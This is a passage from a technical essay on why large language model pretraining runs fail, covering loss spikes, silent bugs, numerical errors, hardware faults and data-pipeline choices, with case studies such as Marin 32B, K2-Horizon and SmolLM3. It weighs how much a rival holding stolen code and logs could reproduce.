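A list of the batches Google skipped would be almost useless to a rival, though, because the rival's model would be in a different state when it reached them. Chen and colleagues show two models trained with the same configuration but different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), and only one has spikes. The rival can copy the procedure for handling spikes but cannot know when it will need to use it.

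Adding learnable multipliers to the normalisation layers was a much simpler way to stop the short spikes. The models that had these spikes lacked the multipliers. When Chen and colleagues added them and repeated the experiment with five pairs of seeds, the spikes disappeared in all five. Many modern models already have these multipliers, so a team that copies a standard design may avoid the problem without knowing it exists.

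### Marin 32B

Marin is an open project that publishes its experiments as it runs them, including the ones that go wrong. In 2025 it trained a model with 32 billion weights, using the same data mixture, optimizer and most of the schedule from its earlier, successful 8-billion-weight model. In effect, the team followed its own recipe at four times the size.

The team had reason to expect a smooth run because trial models with 22 and 70 billion weights had been "buttery smooth", according to Marin's notes on the episode. The new model's loss spiked much more often, but it recovered quickly, and the model was well ahead of the project's other models for the amount of computing used. Some outsiders who saw the loss curve told the team that the run was doomed, while others thought it looked acceptable.

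Worried by the spikes, which tended to follow unusually large gradients, the team lowered the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2 at about step 56,400. The spikes continued, and at about step 72,200 the team began cutting back any optimizer update whose size was more than two standard deviations above the recent average. This filter was accidentally off for several thousand steps, which may have made things worse. The team also had the code skip suspicious updates. These measures made the spikes milder but did not end them.

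Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the loss spiked shortly before step 80,000 and did not return to its old level. The team called this the Bad Spike and wrote of its attempts to fix it that "nothing helped." It first tried skipping the step that had caused the spike. Then it rebuilt the optimizer's running averages from the last good checkpoint, a procedure it called "necromancy", and training was stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. It also replaced AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer, which looked promising until the loss began to climb.

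The team eventually went back to step 80,000 and added QK-norm, keeping the existing weights and raising the learning rate from near zero again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped when the architecture changed but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps, and the spikes disappeared. The finished model did better on average than OLMo 2 32B, until then the best fully open model of its size.

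QK-norm, the fix for the loss spikes, was already public, and the Marin team knew about it. "We just thought it wasn't a necessary idea, not for us", the team wrote in its notes. That was reasonable, since Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-norm and Marin's own trials had gone well without it. The team lacked the judgement to see that this run needed it.

A rival that copied the finished design at the original size would not need that judgement, because the design already includes QK-norm. The rival would probably use QK-norm from the first step, which Marin did not do, but there is little reason to think this would hurt. But a rival with fewer chips might train a smaller version, and a more ambitious one might train a larger version. Either would then be relying on a recipe that had worked at a different size, as Marin was.

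Late in the 8-billion-weight run, the loss diverged as the output layer's weights grew, and a small z-loss stopped the divergence. This is some evidence that the output-layer problem also occurs in ordinary training, outside Chen and colleagues' experiments. The team applied this lesson to the Marin 32B run by using z-loss from the start. That run still had spikes because z-loss, one of the standard remedies, addresses a different fault.

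### K2-Horizon

The best public record of spikes comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. (It is unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.) The team released training logs for every model, including the stretches of training it discarded.

To compare models fairly, the team measures how far the loss at each step is above its recent level:

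spike score = (loss − median loss) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median covers the preceding 1 per cent of the run. MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between the loss and that median. The factor 1.4826 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations. A spike begins when the score exceeds 5 and ends when it has stayed below 2 for three steps. In the table, "kept" spikes are part of the final model's training history, and "discarded" ones occurred in stretches of training that the team later threw away. Only returns to a point more than 250 steps earlier count as rollbacks.

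| Model | Steps | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

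Size alone does not explain these numbers. The largest model was the least stable relative to the length of its run, but the 7B model had far more trouble than the 32B. The 7B and 32B models used the same recipe, with the learning rate adjusted for size, and trained on the same text in the same order. The team credits a new kind of normalisation layer with making training much more stable across the family, but the 7B model had that layer too and still needed 43 rollbacks. Someone with only the 32B model's logs would have badly underestimated what it takes to train the 7B.

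The final loss curve of the 375B flagship would also have misled someone who had nothing else. It omits 184 of the 267 spikes in the first phase, about two thirds, because they occurred on discarded stretches of training. A thief who got the complete logs would see all 267.

Some of the team's own written lessons did not carry over to its next model, K2-Horizon. *K2-V2*, the report on the previous model, advised readers to expect instability early, because the vast majority of spikes had come in the first 40 per cent of training. In K2-Horizon, only about half of the spikes came that early. The team suspects the reason is that it kept the learning rate at its peak for most of the run, whereas K2-V2's had declined from early on.

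*K2-V2* also recommended rolling back only for wide spikes, and both projects used an automatic monitor to do this. For the flagship, the monitor checked the loss every half hour. If ten steps in a row had a loss above 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2, it returned the run to the last checkpoint before the spike. This rule is explicit, but its thresholds fit only one range of loss. In the flagship's second phase, which used a different data mixture, the loss was still about 1.01 at step 50,000, so the old thresholds would have met the first condition nearly all the time. The K2 team warns that the thresholds need retuning when the loss shifts, so a careful reader would know to change them.

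The monitor did not determine how far back to restart the run. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the flagship's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. It spiked again at almost the same place. Of ten such attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The engineers then went back to step 196,000, and training passed that point without a spike.

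New spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run restarted from its latest checkpoint, at step 200,500, more than forty times without getting past the last of these spikes. These restarts are not among the flagship's 40 rollbacks. Training moved on only after a return to step 200,000. The team deliberately did not program the monitor to give up on a checkpoint after several failures, so that repeated failures would alert an engineer, who then decides how far to roll back.

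No document contained the answer that engineer needed. About 3,500 steps were needed the first time and about 500 the second. The gradient would not have given much warning either. The team found that a large gradient raised the odds of a spike only within the ten steps before it, and those steps may already be part of the spike.

Still, trial and error can fairly easily replace this kind of judgement. An inexperienced engineer could go back a little, try again, and go back further if that failed. Returning to step 196,000 discarded about 0.8 per cent of the flagship's pretraining, so even several bad guesses of that size would not have ruined the run. But the rival would need to have kept its older checkpoints. The K2 team saves one about every 250 steps and deletes most over time, but usually keeps every 5,000th. A rival that kept only the latest one to save storage could have been stuck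 at step 200,500 for good.

### Runs that stayed smooth

Some developers report almost no trouble with loss spikes. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens without an irrecoverable loss spike or a rollback. Moonshot AI reported no loss spikes for Kimi K2 over 15.5 trillion tokens. It used Muon with QK-Clip, which shrinks the query and key matrices whenever the attention scores pass a limit. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) plots the unsmoothed loss for all but the first steps and shows one spike. Its developers credit detailed monitoring, which caught problems such as parts of the model that had stopped learning even though the usual statistics looked normal.

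This is the best evidence that a good recipe can prevent spikes. Limits on attention scores are easy to copy, and a monitoring system is at least mostly code. But the word "irrecoverable" does not rule out spikes from which V3 recovered, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has released complete logs like those of K2-Horizon. Both teams are also experienced, and we can't tell from a smooth loss curve how much was due to the settings and how much to the people who chose them.

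*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes "notable instability challenges" in training DeepSeek's next models, which had up to 1.6 trillion weights, more than twice as many as V3. The company had also changed the attention mechanism and the optimizer. Rollbacks stopped the loss spikes only temporarily. DeepSeek's engineers found that the spikes were associated with extreme values in the model's experts, sub-networks of which only a few process each token. The router, the component that chooses which experts process each token, seemed to make the extreme values worse.

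DeepSeek found two remedies. One makes the router choose experts using slightly older weights than the rest of the model, which breaks the feedback between them. This slows training by about 20 per cent, so the code turns it on only after a spike, following a short automatic rollback, and later turns it off. The K2 team left a similar decision to an engineer, whereas DeepSeek put its response into software that a thief could copy. The other remedy keeps values inside the experts within fixed limits, such as −10 and 10. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why either remedy works, but a rival training the same model could use both without understanding them.

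Experience with the previous model had not been enough to prevent trouble with the next, as OpenAI also found with GPT-4.5. A rival that wanted to go beyond V4 would have to diagnose the next fault itself.

Developers don't always use a published remedy in time. *InfiX-V1* (2026) traces most of its model's loss spikes to low numerical precision and to extreme values, some of them in the experts of the last few layers. The developers limited the extreme values much as DeepSeek had done. The loss rose briefly, then fell below that of the run without the limits. OpenAI had described this kind of limit in 2025, but the InfiX team, like Marin, added its fix only partway through the run, after the spikes had become obvious.

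## Silent bugs, numerical errors and unfamiliar hardware

Some faults leave the model worse than it should be even though the loss falls smoothly. These silent bugs are more dangerous to a newcomer than visible loss spikes, because nothing on the monitoring screen shows that anything is wrong.

Suppose a healthy run would end at a loss of 2.00 and a bug raises this to 2.05. The model then gives the correct token about 5 per cent less probability on (geometric) average. Both loss curves drop steeply and then flatten out, so an engineer who sees only the buggy run's curve can't tell that anything is wrong unless they know what the loss should have been.

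An experienced team can compare the run with its last model. A newcomer can't simply take a number from another developer's report, because the loss per token depends on how that developer cut the text into tokens. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a report on a model with about a trillion weights, avoids this problem by comparing models on the same test texts in bits per byte:

bits per byte = total loss over the text / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

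Anyone can calculate this for a model whose weights are public. But a finished model is a poor guide to how a healthy run should look a tenth of the way through, when a team would most like to catch a problem.

### SmolLM3

Hugging Face gives the fullest account of a silent bug. Its team tested the design of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, in trial runs of 100 billion tokens, then launched the full run of 11 trillion tokens on 384 Nvidia H100 chips. Within hours, throughput (the number of tokens processed per second) fell sharply.

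The engineers suspected the hardware, and their monitoring showed that the worst drops coincided with slow reads from disk. The cluster's shared storage was nearly full, so it kept moving parts of the 24-terabyte training dataset to slower storage during training. The team responded by copying the whole dataset to every node (a server with eight chips). But a replacement for a failed node then arrived empty and took at least an hour and a half to fill, so the team kept a spare node with the data already on it.

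Throughput still dropped occasionally. The engineers could reproduce the drops on any single node, which ruled out a hardware fault. The only remaining difference from the trial runs was the number of steps. The dataloader, the program that feeds text to the model, was building an index that grew with the length of the run. The team realised it had never used this dataloader for large-scale pretraining and replaced it with the one from its previous model, SmolLM2.

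The loss was now noisier, which reminded the engineers of a shuffling bug they had tracked down a few years earlier. They checked the new dataloader and found that it read consecutive passages from the same document, so one long, low-quality file of code could fill an entire batch. They shuffled the data and launched again. A newcomer might have accepted the noise as normal, since nothing written about SmolLM3 at that point would have explained it.

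The second launch went smoothly for two days. At about 1 trillion tokens, the team compared SmolLM3's test scores with SmolLM2's at the same stage. SmolLM3 was doing worse, even though it had nearly twice as many weights and better data. Its loss was still falling and its scores were still rising, but too slowly.

SmolLM2 fit on one chip during training. SmolLM3 did not, so the team used tensor parallelism, which splits large weight matrices between two chips. Each chip initialized its half with random numbers, but the code gave both chips the same random seed, so they drew the same numbers.

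A small example shows why this matters. Take two neurons, one on each chip, that together add the following to a layer's output:

b₁ f(a₁x) + b₂ f(a₂x)

If a₁ = a₂ and b₁ = b₂, both neurons get the same gradient at every step and stay equal. The pair can then do no more than one neuron with twice the output weight. The symmetry in the real model may have been less exact, since Hugging Face describes the starting weights only as correlated, but it would help explain why a model with 3 billion weights was doing no better than one with 1.7 billion.

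The trial runs had the same bug, but their results had looked sensible. The team had used them to compare designs, and a bug that holds every design back about equally doesn't change which one performs best. A scaling ladder can therefore lead to good settings without revealing a fault that all its models share.

To confirm the cause, the engineers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without tensor parallelism, and the loss was consistently higher with it. They fixed the bug by adding each chip's position number to its seed. They found and fixed it within a day of noticing the poor scores because they had already tested nearly every other difference from SmolLM2.

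They then decided to start over, because half the weights had bad starting values and the finished model would probably have been no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the training cost. Training on the discarded trillion tokens had used about 20,000 chip-hours, or roughly $40,000 at two dollars an hour. A rival in the same position would have failed cheaply on its first attempt, but without SmolLM2 for comparison, it might have finished the run and never learned why the model was mediocre.

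Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, which announced the model in July 2025, offered readers "the complete recipe". Its account of pretraining mentions that the model was split across two chips, but not the bug or the decision to start over. Hugging Face described both in its playbook that October. When a reader asked why the team had split such a small model, an author answered that it did not fit on one chip and that the split had little effect on speed. Somebody who followed the announcement with their own training code could have made the same mistake.

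The announcement also promised the training logs and intermediate checkpoints. Another team training a model of this size could use them to compare its run with a healthy one at every stage. The playbook advises teams to ask the developers of open models for such checkpoints, and a newcomer's disadvantage is smaller where developers share them.

### The GPT-4.5 summation bug

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run hit a bug in PyTorch, the public software library that most AI developers build on. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of OpenAI's recorded discussion, quotes the staff as saying that they had several unsolved problems with different symptoms and voted on the likely cause. The correct answer, a simple summation in PyTorch, got the fewest votes. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* identifies the summation function as torch.sum.

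OpenAI mostly used specialised code for its calculations and fell back on PyTorch's standard functions for minor ones, according to a team member quoted in *GPT-4.5*. An engineer reading the code noticed that the run was reaching a path that most PyTorch users never hit. A one-line fix resolved all the outstanding problems, including some that had seemed unrelated.

The bug probably caused some visible failures. The staff talked about rare crashes, while Weights & Biases describes "silent correctness failures". But a rare crash is easy to blame on a bad chip, especially on a new cluster where chips are failing. OpenAI's engineers guessed wrong about the cause even though the company had built tools to tell hardware faults from software bugs.

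A rival that stole the repository after the fix would not have to repeat this search, as long as the files included OpenAI's version of PyTorch or recorded exactly which version to use.

### Sums that stop growing

In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, repeats a story about another faulty sum. He heard that GPT-4's training was slow and went badly at first because OpenAI was adding up gradients from different chips in FP16, a 16-bit number format. This is hearsay from a source he does not name, but the arithmetic behind it is sound, and anyone can check it.

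FP16 stores eleven significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2,048. Just above that, the gap between neighbouring numbers is 2. The sum 2,048 + 1 lies halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2,048, so repeatedly adding 1 never raises the total above 2,048. Patel puts this limit at 1,024, which is too low. Bfloat16 (BF16) stores only eight significant digits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

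| Format | Significant binary digits | Exact for whole numbers up to | 10,000 ones, added one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 256 | 256 |
| FP16 | 11 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| FP32 | 24 | 16,777,216 | 10,000 |

Chips that train copies of the same model must add their gradients together. In one common method, the chips form a ring, and each adds its own values to a running total before passing it on. If 10,000 chips each contributed 1, the FP16 total would be about a fifth of the correct value. Real gradients vary in size and sign, so the error would be less severe, but small contributions would still be lost whenever the running total was large.

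A trial on 1,000 chips would give the correct total of 1,000, because the fault appears only in longer sums. The fault also depends on the order of addition. If the chips add their numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, 8,192 ones come to exactly 8,192 even in FP16. The same line of code could therefore work on one cluster and fail on another that is larger or adds in a different order.

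The main danger is that such errors tend to have the same sign. Random errors largely cancel, so 10,000 of them typically add up to about 100 times a single error, rather than the 10,000 times they would reach if they all had the same sign. Patel's notes describe this as the difference between variance, which averages out, and bias, which compounds.

Both standard remedies are public. Microsoft AI adds gradients from different chips in FP32. When it has to convert gradients to a less precise format, it uses stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the average correct. In FP16, 2,048 + 1 would become 2,048 half the time and 2,050 the other half, so rounding errors tend to cancel out instead of biasing the sum.

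Some bugs make the loss misleadingly low. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert can select which tokens to process from the whole batch, so whether it processes a given token may depend on tokens that come later in the text. This can leak information that lowers the loss during training but is unavailable in use, when the later tokens do not exist yet. Patel reports rumours that similar faults hurt Llama 4 and Gemini 2 Pro. His contact expects new faults at each new scale.

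### Early-warning monitors

Engineers can catch some of these faults earlier if they monitor more than the loss. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one monitor for attention and another for the router that assigns tokens to experts.

The attention fault occurs in FlashAttention, a widely used program that calculates attention without storing the full table of scores. At low precision, its gradient calculation can make small errors that keep pushing the weights in the same few directions. The monitor takes the change in the attention weights over the last 500 steps and measures how many directions it is spread over:

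stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

The σ values are the sizes of the change along each of its separate directions, largest first. The stable rank is 1 for a change along one direction and 100 for a change spread evenly over 100 directions. A persistent error should therefore lower the stable rank.

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights, about 1 billion of them active for each token, and deliberately reduced the precision of its attention gradients. In the most heavily damaged run, the loss began to rise at about step 19,000. By step 15,000, the stable rank had fallen to 51 per cent of its value in a healthy run, while the loss was still falling and test scores were still improving. The overall size of the updates was 104 per cent of normal, so a monitor that tracked only size would have missed the fault.

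The router monitor measures how evenly the router spreads its probabilities over the experts for each token:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

With 128 experts, router entropy can be at most ln 128, or about 4.85. A value near zero means that the router puts nearly all its weight on one expert. At the highest learning rate that Huang and colleagues tried, the entropy dropped early and stayed low, even with a penalty meant to balance the experts' workloads. The two monitors also helped to locate the fault. At step 15,000 of the damaged attention run, router entropy was still within 0.6 per cent of normal.

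The 4,000-step warning comes from an artificial and very severe attention fault, and the warning may be longer or shorter for real faults. The researchers also had a healthy run for comparison, which is necessary because even normal updates can have a low stable rank. Normal entropy varies widely, from about 49 to 94 per cent of the maximum among the open models they examined. A rival could easily copy the monitors but would still need to know which readings were normal for its model. The original logs might contain those readings, but otherwise the rival would need its own runs to find them, because the attention readings depend on weights that the recipe leaves out.

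### Machine failures and wrong numbers

Training runs stop more often as they use more machines, because a single failure can stop the whole run. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 failures in 54 days on about 16,000 chips. That is one failure every three hours, though only about one per chip every five and a half years. The paper also reports that 99 per cent of the recoveries were automatic.

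Microsoft's more recent run lost little time despite such failures. Microsoft AI measures this with goodput, the time a run would have taken without problems divided by the time it actually took. Goodput was 90 per cent on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, with 51 hours lost, which implies that the run lasted about three weeks. Of those 51 hours, 18 were lost to slow running, 14 to stoppages and 6.5 to repeating steps after returning to a checkpoint.

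A rival could lose several times as much and still finish. But Microsoft had prepared its cluster carefully, testing every node by itself, then the connections within each rack, then selected connections between racks. Several racks had fewer than 16 healthy nodes, and Microsoft kept them out of its large runs. Deciphr AI quotes OpenAI's staff as saying that failures are much more common early in the life of a new generation of hardware. A rival with a newly built cluster would therefore start when failures are most common.

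A run can also hang without an error message. Foreman, who trains models on the Aurora supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, describes a run that stopped at step 37 on a Friday evening in May 2026, though its processes still appeared to be alive. After 30 minutes without output, a watchdog program killed the run, replaced one node on a guess and restarted the run. The person in charge did not have to do anything. Foreman's tools are public, so a rival could benefit from this operating experience without having gained it firsthand.

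A chip that returns wrong numbers without stopping, a fault engineers call silent data corruption, is harder to deal with. Microsoft AI guards against it partly by making training deterministic, so that two runs with the same hardware, settings and software produce bit-for-bit identical models. The order of addition can change a result. In BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, whereas 256 + (1 + 1) is 258, so Microsoft fixed the order of its sums throughout the system, giving up some speed. After a restart, its engineers compare the loss on repeated steps with the loss recorded the first time, and any difference points to a fault.

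Deterministic training would also make stolen logs much more useful. With the same data, software and arrangement of chips, the rival's loss should match the original's exactly from the first step, so even a tiny error would show up at once. On a different cluster, rounding would make the loss curves differ slightly from the start. The rival could still spot a large gap, but would have to judge whether a small one mattered.

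### Moving to another cluster

Microsoft's model has 512 experts in each expert layer, spread over 64 chips that exchange data through fast links within a single rack. Microsoft's older H100 servers link only eight chips this way. A rival with H100s would have to send the experts' data over a slower network or divide the model differently.

Dividing the model differently across chips can be risky as well as slow. The faulty seeds did no harm to SmolLM2, which fit on one chip, and mattered only when Hugging Face had to split a larger model. A rival whose chips have less memory may have to use parts of the stolen code that the original team never ran at full scale. Those parts can contain bugs that never affected the original model and so wouldn't appear in the documents or logs.

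Moving between chips from the same manufacturer also takes work. Microsoft AI built its early prototypes on H100s and then switched to GB200s. Its first large model on the new chips initially used about 18 per cent of their rated arithmetic capacity. Over several generations of the model, the team made more than twenty improvements to keep the figure above 20 per cent. It also had to clear leftover memory on each restart, because GB200 systems could otherwise get stuck in a loop of crashes. This fix is easy to write down, but it doesn't help a rival that uses other chips.

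Aurora uses Intel chips, so Foreman's team had to adapt TorchTitan, a public training framework. TorchTitan's developers kept changing it, and the team merged those changes 46 times in seven weeks. Any merge could have silently altered the random numbers, so the team ran 50 test steps after each one and accepted the new version only if the loss, gradient size and memory use matched the old values exactly.

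Foreman thinks that this test and automatic replacement of failed nodes would work on any hardware. He says that engineers have to work out compiler settings, settings for communication between chips and optimizer stability again, among other things. One optimizer beat AdamW at a batch size of 48 sequences but lost to it at 384, and Foreman says that its learning rate needs retuning. A rival that changes the batch size to suit its cluster therefore can't rely on the original settings.

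Foreman's team finished two models with 2 billion weights, one of them after nearly 7.8 trillion tokens. An attempt at 80 billion weights failed within 14 steps with each of three optimizers, and one of those runs used about 6,100 node-hours. Foreman blames BF16 arithmetic at the model's unusual width, and found that a slower warm-up, a limit on gradient size and a different split across chips made training stable. These failures suggest that success with a small model on a new system does not guarantee success with a large one. They are weak evidence about Intel's hardware in particular, because the same model might have failed on Nvidia chips too.

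### Which fixes a leaked repository would include

The full repository would include the fix for every bug the original team had repaired in its code, such as correct seeds, a working dataloader and 32-bit sums. In the earlier model of first-attempt success, these bugs are part of w, the share of problems whose remedy is already in the documents.

This protection is weaker if the rival has to adapt the code. An engineer rewriting the program for other hardware could easily leave out the step that adds a chip's position to a random seed, because it looks arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know the reason for it. A comment in the code or a link to the original bug report would help. Replacing a library the code depends on can also introduce new bugs, even if the rival copies every line of the company's own program correctly.

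The rival would face its own overloaded storage, broken nodes and unreliable network. Most of these faults stop or slow the run, so they waste time and money but do not usually damage the model. Exceptions include silent corruption and bugs in code that only the rival's arrangement of chips uses. The rival can best guard against these by comparing its loss curve with the original run's. This is a closer comparison than Hugging Face had when it judged SmolLM3 against a smaller, older model.

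That comparison works well only if the rival trains on the same text. If the rival had to rebuild the dataset, a difference in the loss could come from the data, and the rival would not know whether there was also a bug.

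## Data pipelines and what the documents leave out

A rival without the original training text has to rebuild it by repeating every step of the data pipeline, from raw web pages to training batches. Nearly every step involves choices that change the text without producing an error message.

### From crawl to training batch

Most pipelines start from a crawl, a bulk download of web pages. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, offers both the raw pages and a plain-text version. The plain text still contains menus and boilerplate, so *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, extracted the main text from the raw pages instead. The choice of extractor affects how much text remains after filtering. *AICC* (2025), which introduces a new web corpus, applied identical filters to the output of two extractors and got 372 billion tokens from one and 317 billion from the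 other.

Filters then remove spam, repetitive pages and unwanted languages, and each needs numerical limits. The pipeline in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) has a single rule for duplicated phrases of five to ten words, which uses six limits and removed 13 per cent of the input. A limit that is slightly too strict can remove song lyrics and tables along with the spam.

Deduplication removes pages that are nearly copies of one another. The Turkish team used MinHash, a common method that gives each document a set of short fingerprints, here 112 of them in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints in any group match. If s is the share of the documents' short phrases that occur in both, then:

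chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

When 112 MinHash hashes are split into 14 groups of eight, two documents with half their phrases in common have about a 5 per cent chance of matching. Splitting the same hashes into 28 groups of four raises the chance to about 84 per cent. A note that mentions only "MinHash with 112 hashes" could therefore describe either a cautious filter or a very aggressive one.

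Decontamination removes test questions from the training data, because a model that has seen them gets misleading scores. For *K2-Horizon*, the team searched for runs of eight tokens that matched test questions and removed 88,625 documents. Such a search misses paraphrased or translated questions.

Intuitions about quality can be wrong when deciding how much of each source to include in the training data. When Marin tested additions to the data for its 8-billion-parameter model, extra text from "high-quality" sources such as Wikipedia lowered the loss on similar text but made general test scores worse. The team thinks ordinary web pages contain more of the formats that tests use, such as multiple-choice questions. Scores improved when half of the added text came from FLAN, a collection of instruction tasks.

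Finally, the pipeline shuffles the documents and packs them into sequences of fixed length. A poor shuffle fills batches with related text, as SmolLM3's replacement dataloader did. Careless packing lets the model draw on an unrelated document earlier in the same sequence. The 8-billion-weight Marin model's loss rose on several test sets because their texts ended with a space, unlike its training texts.

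### Why "30 trillion tokens of filtered web text" is not an instruction

Short descriptions of training data are common. Microsoft AI introduces its corpus as 30 trillion tokens from public and licensed sources, including web pages, code, books and news, before describing it in more detail. A rival with only a summary like this would not know what dataset to build.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of a random sample of Common Crawl several standard filters keep. The last column applies the same rates to the full 240-trillion-token pool they sampled from.

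| Filter | Share kept | Trillions of tokens left from 240 |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 121 |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% | 109 |
| English only | 28.2% | 68 |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 31 |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 5 |

The real DCLM-Baseline dataset has about 3.8 trillion tokens, perhaps because a larger pool contains more duplicates. A developer could train on "30 trillion tokens of filtered web text" by using the RefinedWeb selection once or by repeating DCLM-Baseline eight times. These are very different training data, and earlier work that Mohri and colleagues cite found diminishing returns after about four repetitions.

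A recipe would also need to give the filter's cutoff, not just its name. The K2 team scored 6.75 trillion tokens of web text with three quality classifiers, sorted each classifier's scores into 20 buckets, and assigned each document to the highest of its three buckets. The top bucket held 980 billion tokens and the next one 915 billion. Lowering the cutoff for "high quality" to include the second bucket would therefore nearly double the selection.

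Mohri and colleagues' results also suggest that filters may eventually stop mattering. They trained models of up to 7 billion weights and found that the larger ones, given enough training, did better on unfiltered text than on any filtered version. Small models or short runs still did better with filtering. By extrapolation, they estimate that the unfiltered pool could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Microsoft's model, with 35 billion active weights and 30 trillion training tokens, took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. The threshold is roughly 160,000 times higher, so a rival today still needs good filters.

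### Marin's shuffle and the leaked test questions

The team ended the Marin 32B run's loss spikes by adding QK-norm, but the run also had two problems with its data. Both appeared during the cooldown, the last stage of pretraining, when the team lowered the learning rate and added better text.

Near step 190,000 the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text did not change. That usually happens when a team changes the data mixture, but Marin had not changed it. The engineers suspected the shuffle, which chose the block of data to read at step x by the rule

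position = (a × x + b) mod N

where N is the number of blocks and a and b are fixed whole numbers. If a and N have no common factor, the rule visits every block exactly once, and it needs almost no memory. But suppose that a is 3 and there are a million blocks. Training would read blocks 0, 3, 6 and so on, going through the whole file three times in its stored order. If the file groups similar documents together, the model gets long stretches of similar text.

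The team replaced this rule with a Feistel shuffle, which splits the binary digits of the position into two halves and scrambles them over several rounds. The shift did not recur, and the loss fell on all the held-out text.

An engineer can't assume that a shift in training loss is a fault. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a small model with a fully documented run, the average training loss rose from 2.56 to 2.66 between 150 and 250 billion tokens, while the loss on held-out text kept falling. The developers attributed the rise to uneven data. A fault and an intended change in the data can produce similar loss curves, so a newcomer would need to know whether the data was supposed to change.

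Marin's other problem showed up on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the team's comparison. Surprisingly, the cause was that it had trained on the test questions, which were in a file called test.json in a bundle of mathematics data the team had downloaded. The answers in that file had a different format from the one Marin's test software used, and the model seems to have learned to assign the software's format a very low probability. The model also did poorly on another mathematics test with no known contamination, so this may not explain all of its weakness.

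Marin's engineers had already changed their code to leave out test.json, but the cluster still held a copy of the data from before the change. The model trained on that copy, so its training data included test.json even though the code excluded it. A thief who took the code and downloaded the bundle again would have avoided this mistake, but copying the cluster's files would have repeated it.

The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the cooldown, discarding 1.07 trillion tokens of training, about a sixth of the length of the final run. GSM8K rose from 54.7 to 69.1 per cent and the average over 19 tests from 63.0 to 65.2. The team had also changed its mathematics data and added Python code, so these gains do not come only from the two repairs. This counts as a rollback under the definition of first-attempt success, and a rival could manage one of the same size if it noticed the fault.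 Marin noticed because a score was suspiciously low. Contamination more often makes scores suspiciously high, and a hopeful team is less likely to investigate a high score.

### Repeated and random text

Bad data can also make training unstable. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on the open OLMo 2 models, reports finding many long repetitions of the same few tokens in the batches where the previous model's loss had spiked. The paper describes the link as real but not deterministic. The same repeated text could cause a spike in a large model but not in a small one, or in one ordering of the data but not after a reshuffle. It also appeared in batches that caused no spike.

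"2 OLMo 2 Furious" reports removing every document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times. The training program also detects any remaining repetitions and ignores them when it calculates the loss. Handling repetitions this way eliminated many of the sudden jumps in the gradient, but not all of them, and did not affect the gradient's slow growth over the run. The filter's thresholds are easy to copy, but someone who took only the data pipeline would miss the safeguard in the training program.

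Real data contains many kinds of fault at once, so Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, added random tokens to clean text and varied one thing at a time. They trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion weights, with 20 random seeds for each setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous low for at least 600 steps. None of the runs on clean text diverged.

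Many training runs diverged when noise was added to the data. For a model with 540 million weights, no run diverged when 30 per cent of the tokens were noise, but every run did at 70 per cent. Noise drawn from only five different tokens was much more harmful than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary, and whether those five tokens were common or rare made almost no difference. The greater harm from five-token noise fits the OLMo 2 finding on repetitive text, since random text made from so few tokens is very repetitive.

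Larger models diverged more often, mainly because they had more layers; making the layers wider had little effect. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion weights diverged in 3 of 20 runs with only 5 per cent noise. A rival that tests its data on small, shallow models could therefore approve a dataset that later makes a deep one diverge.

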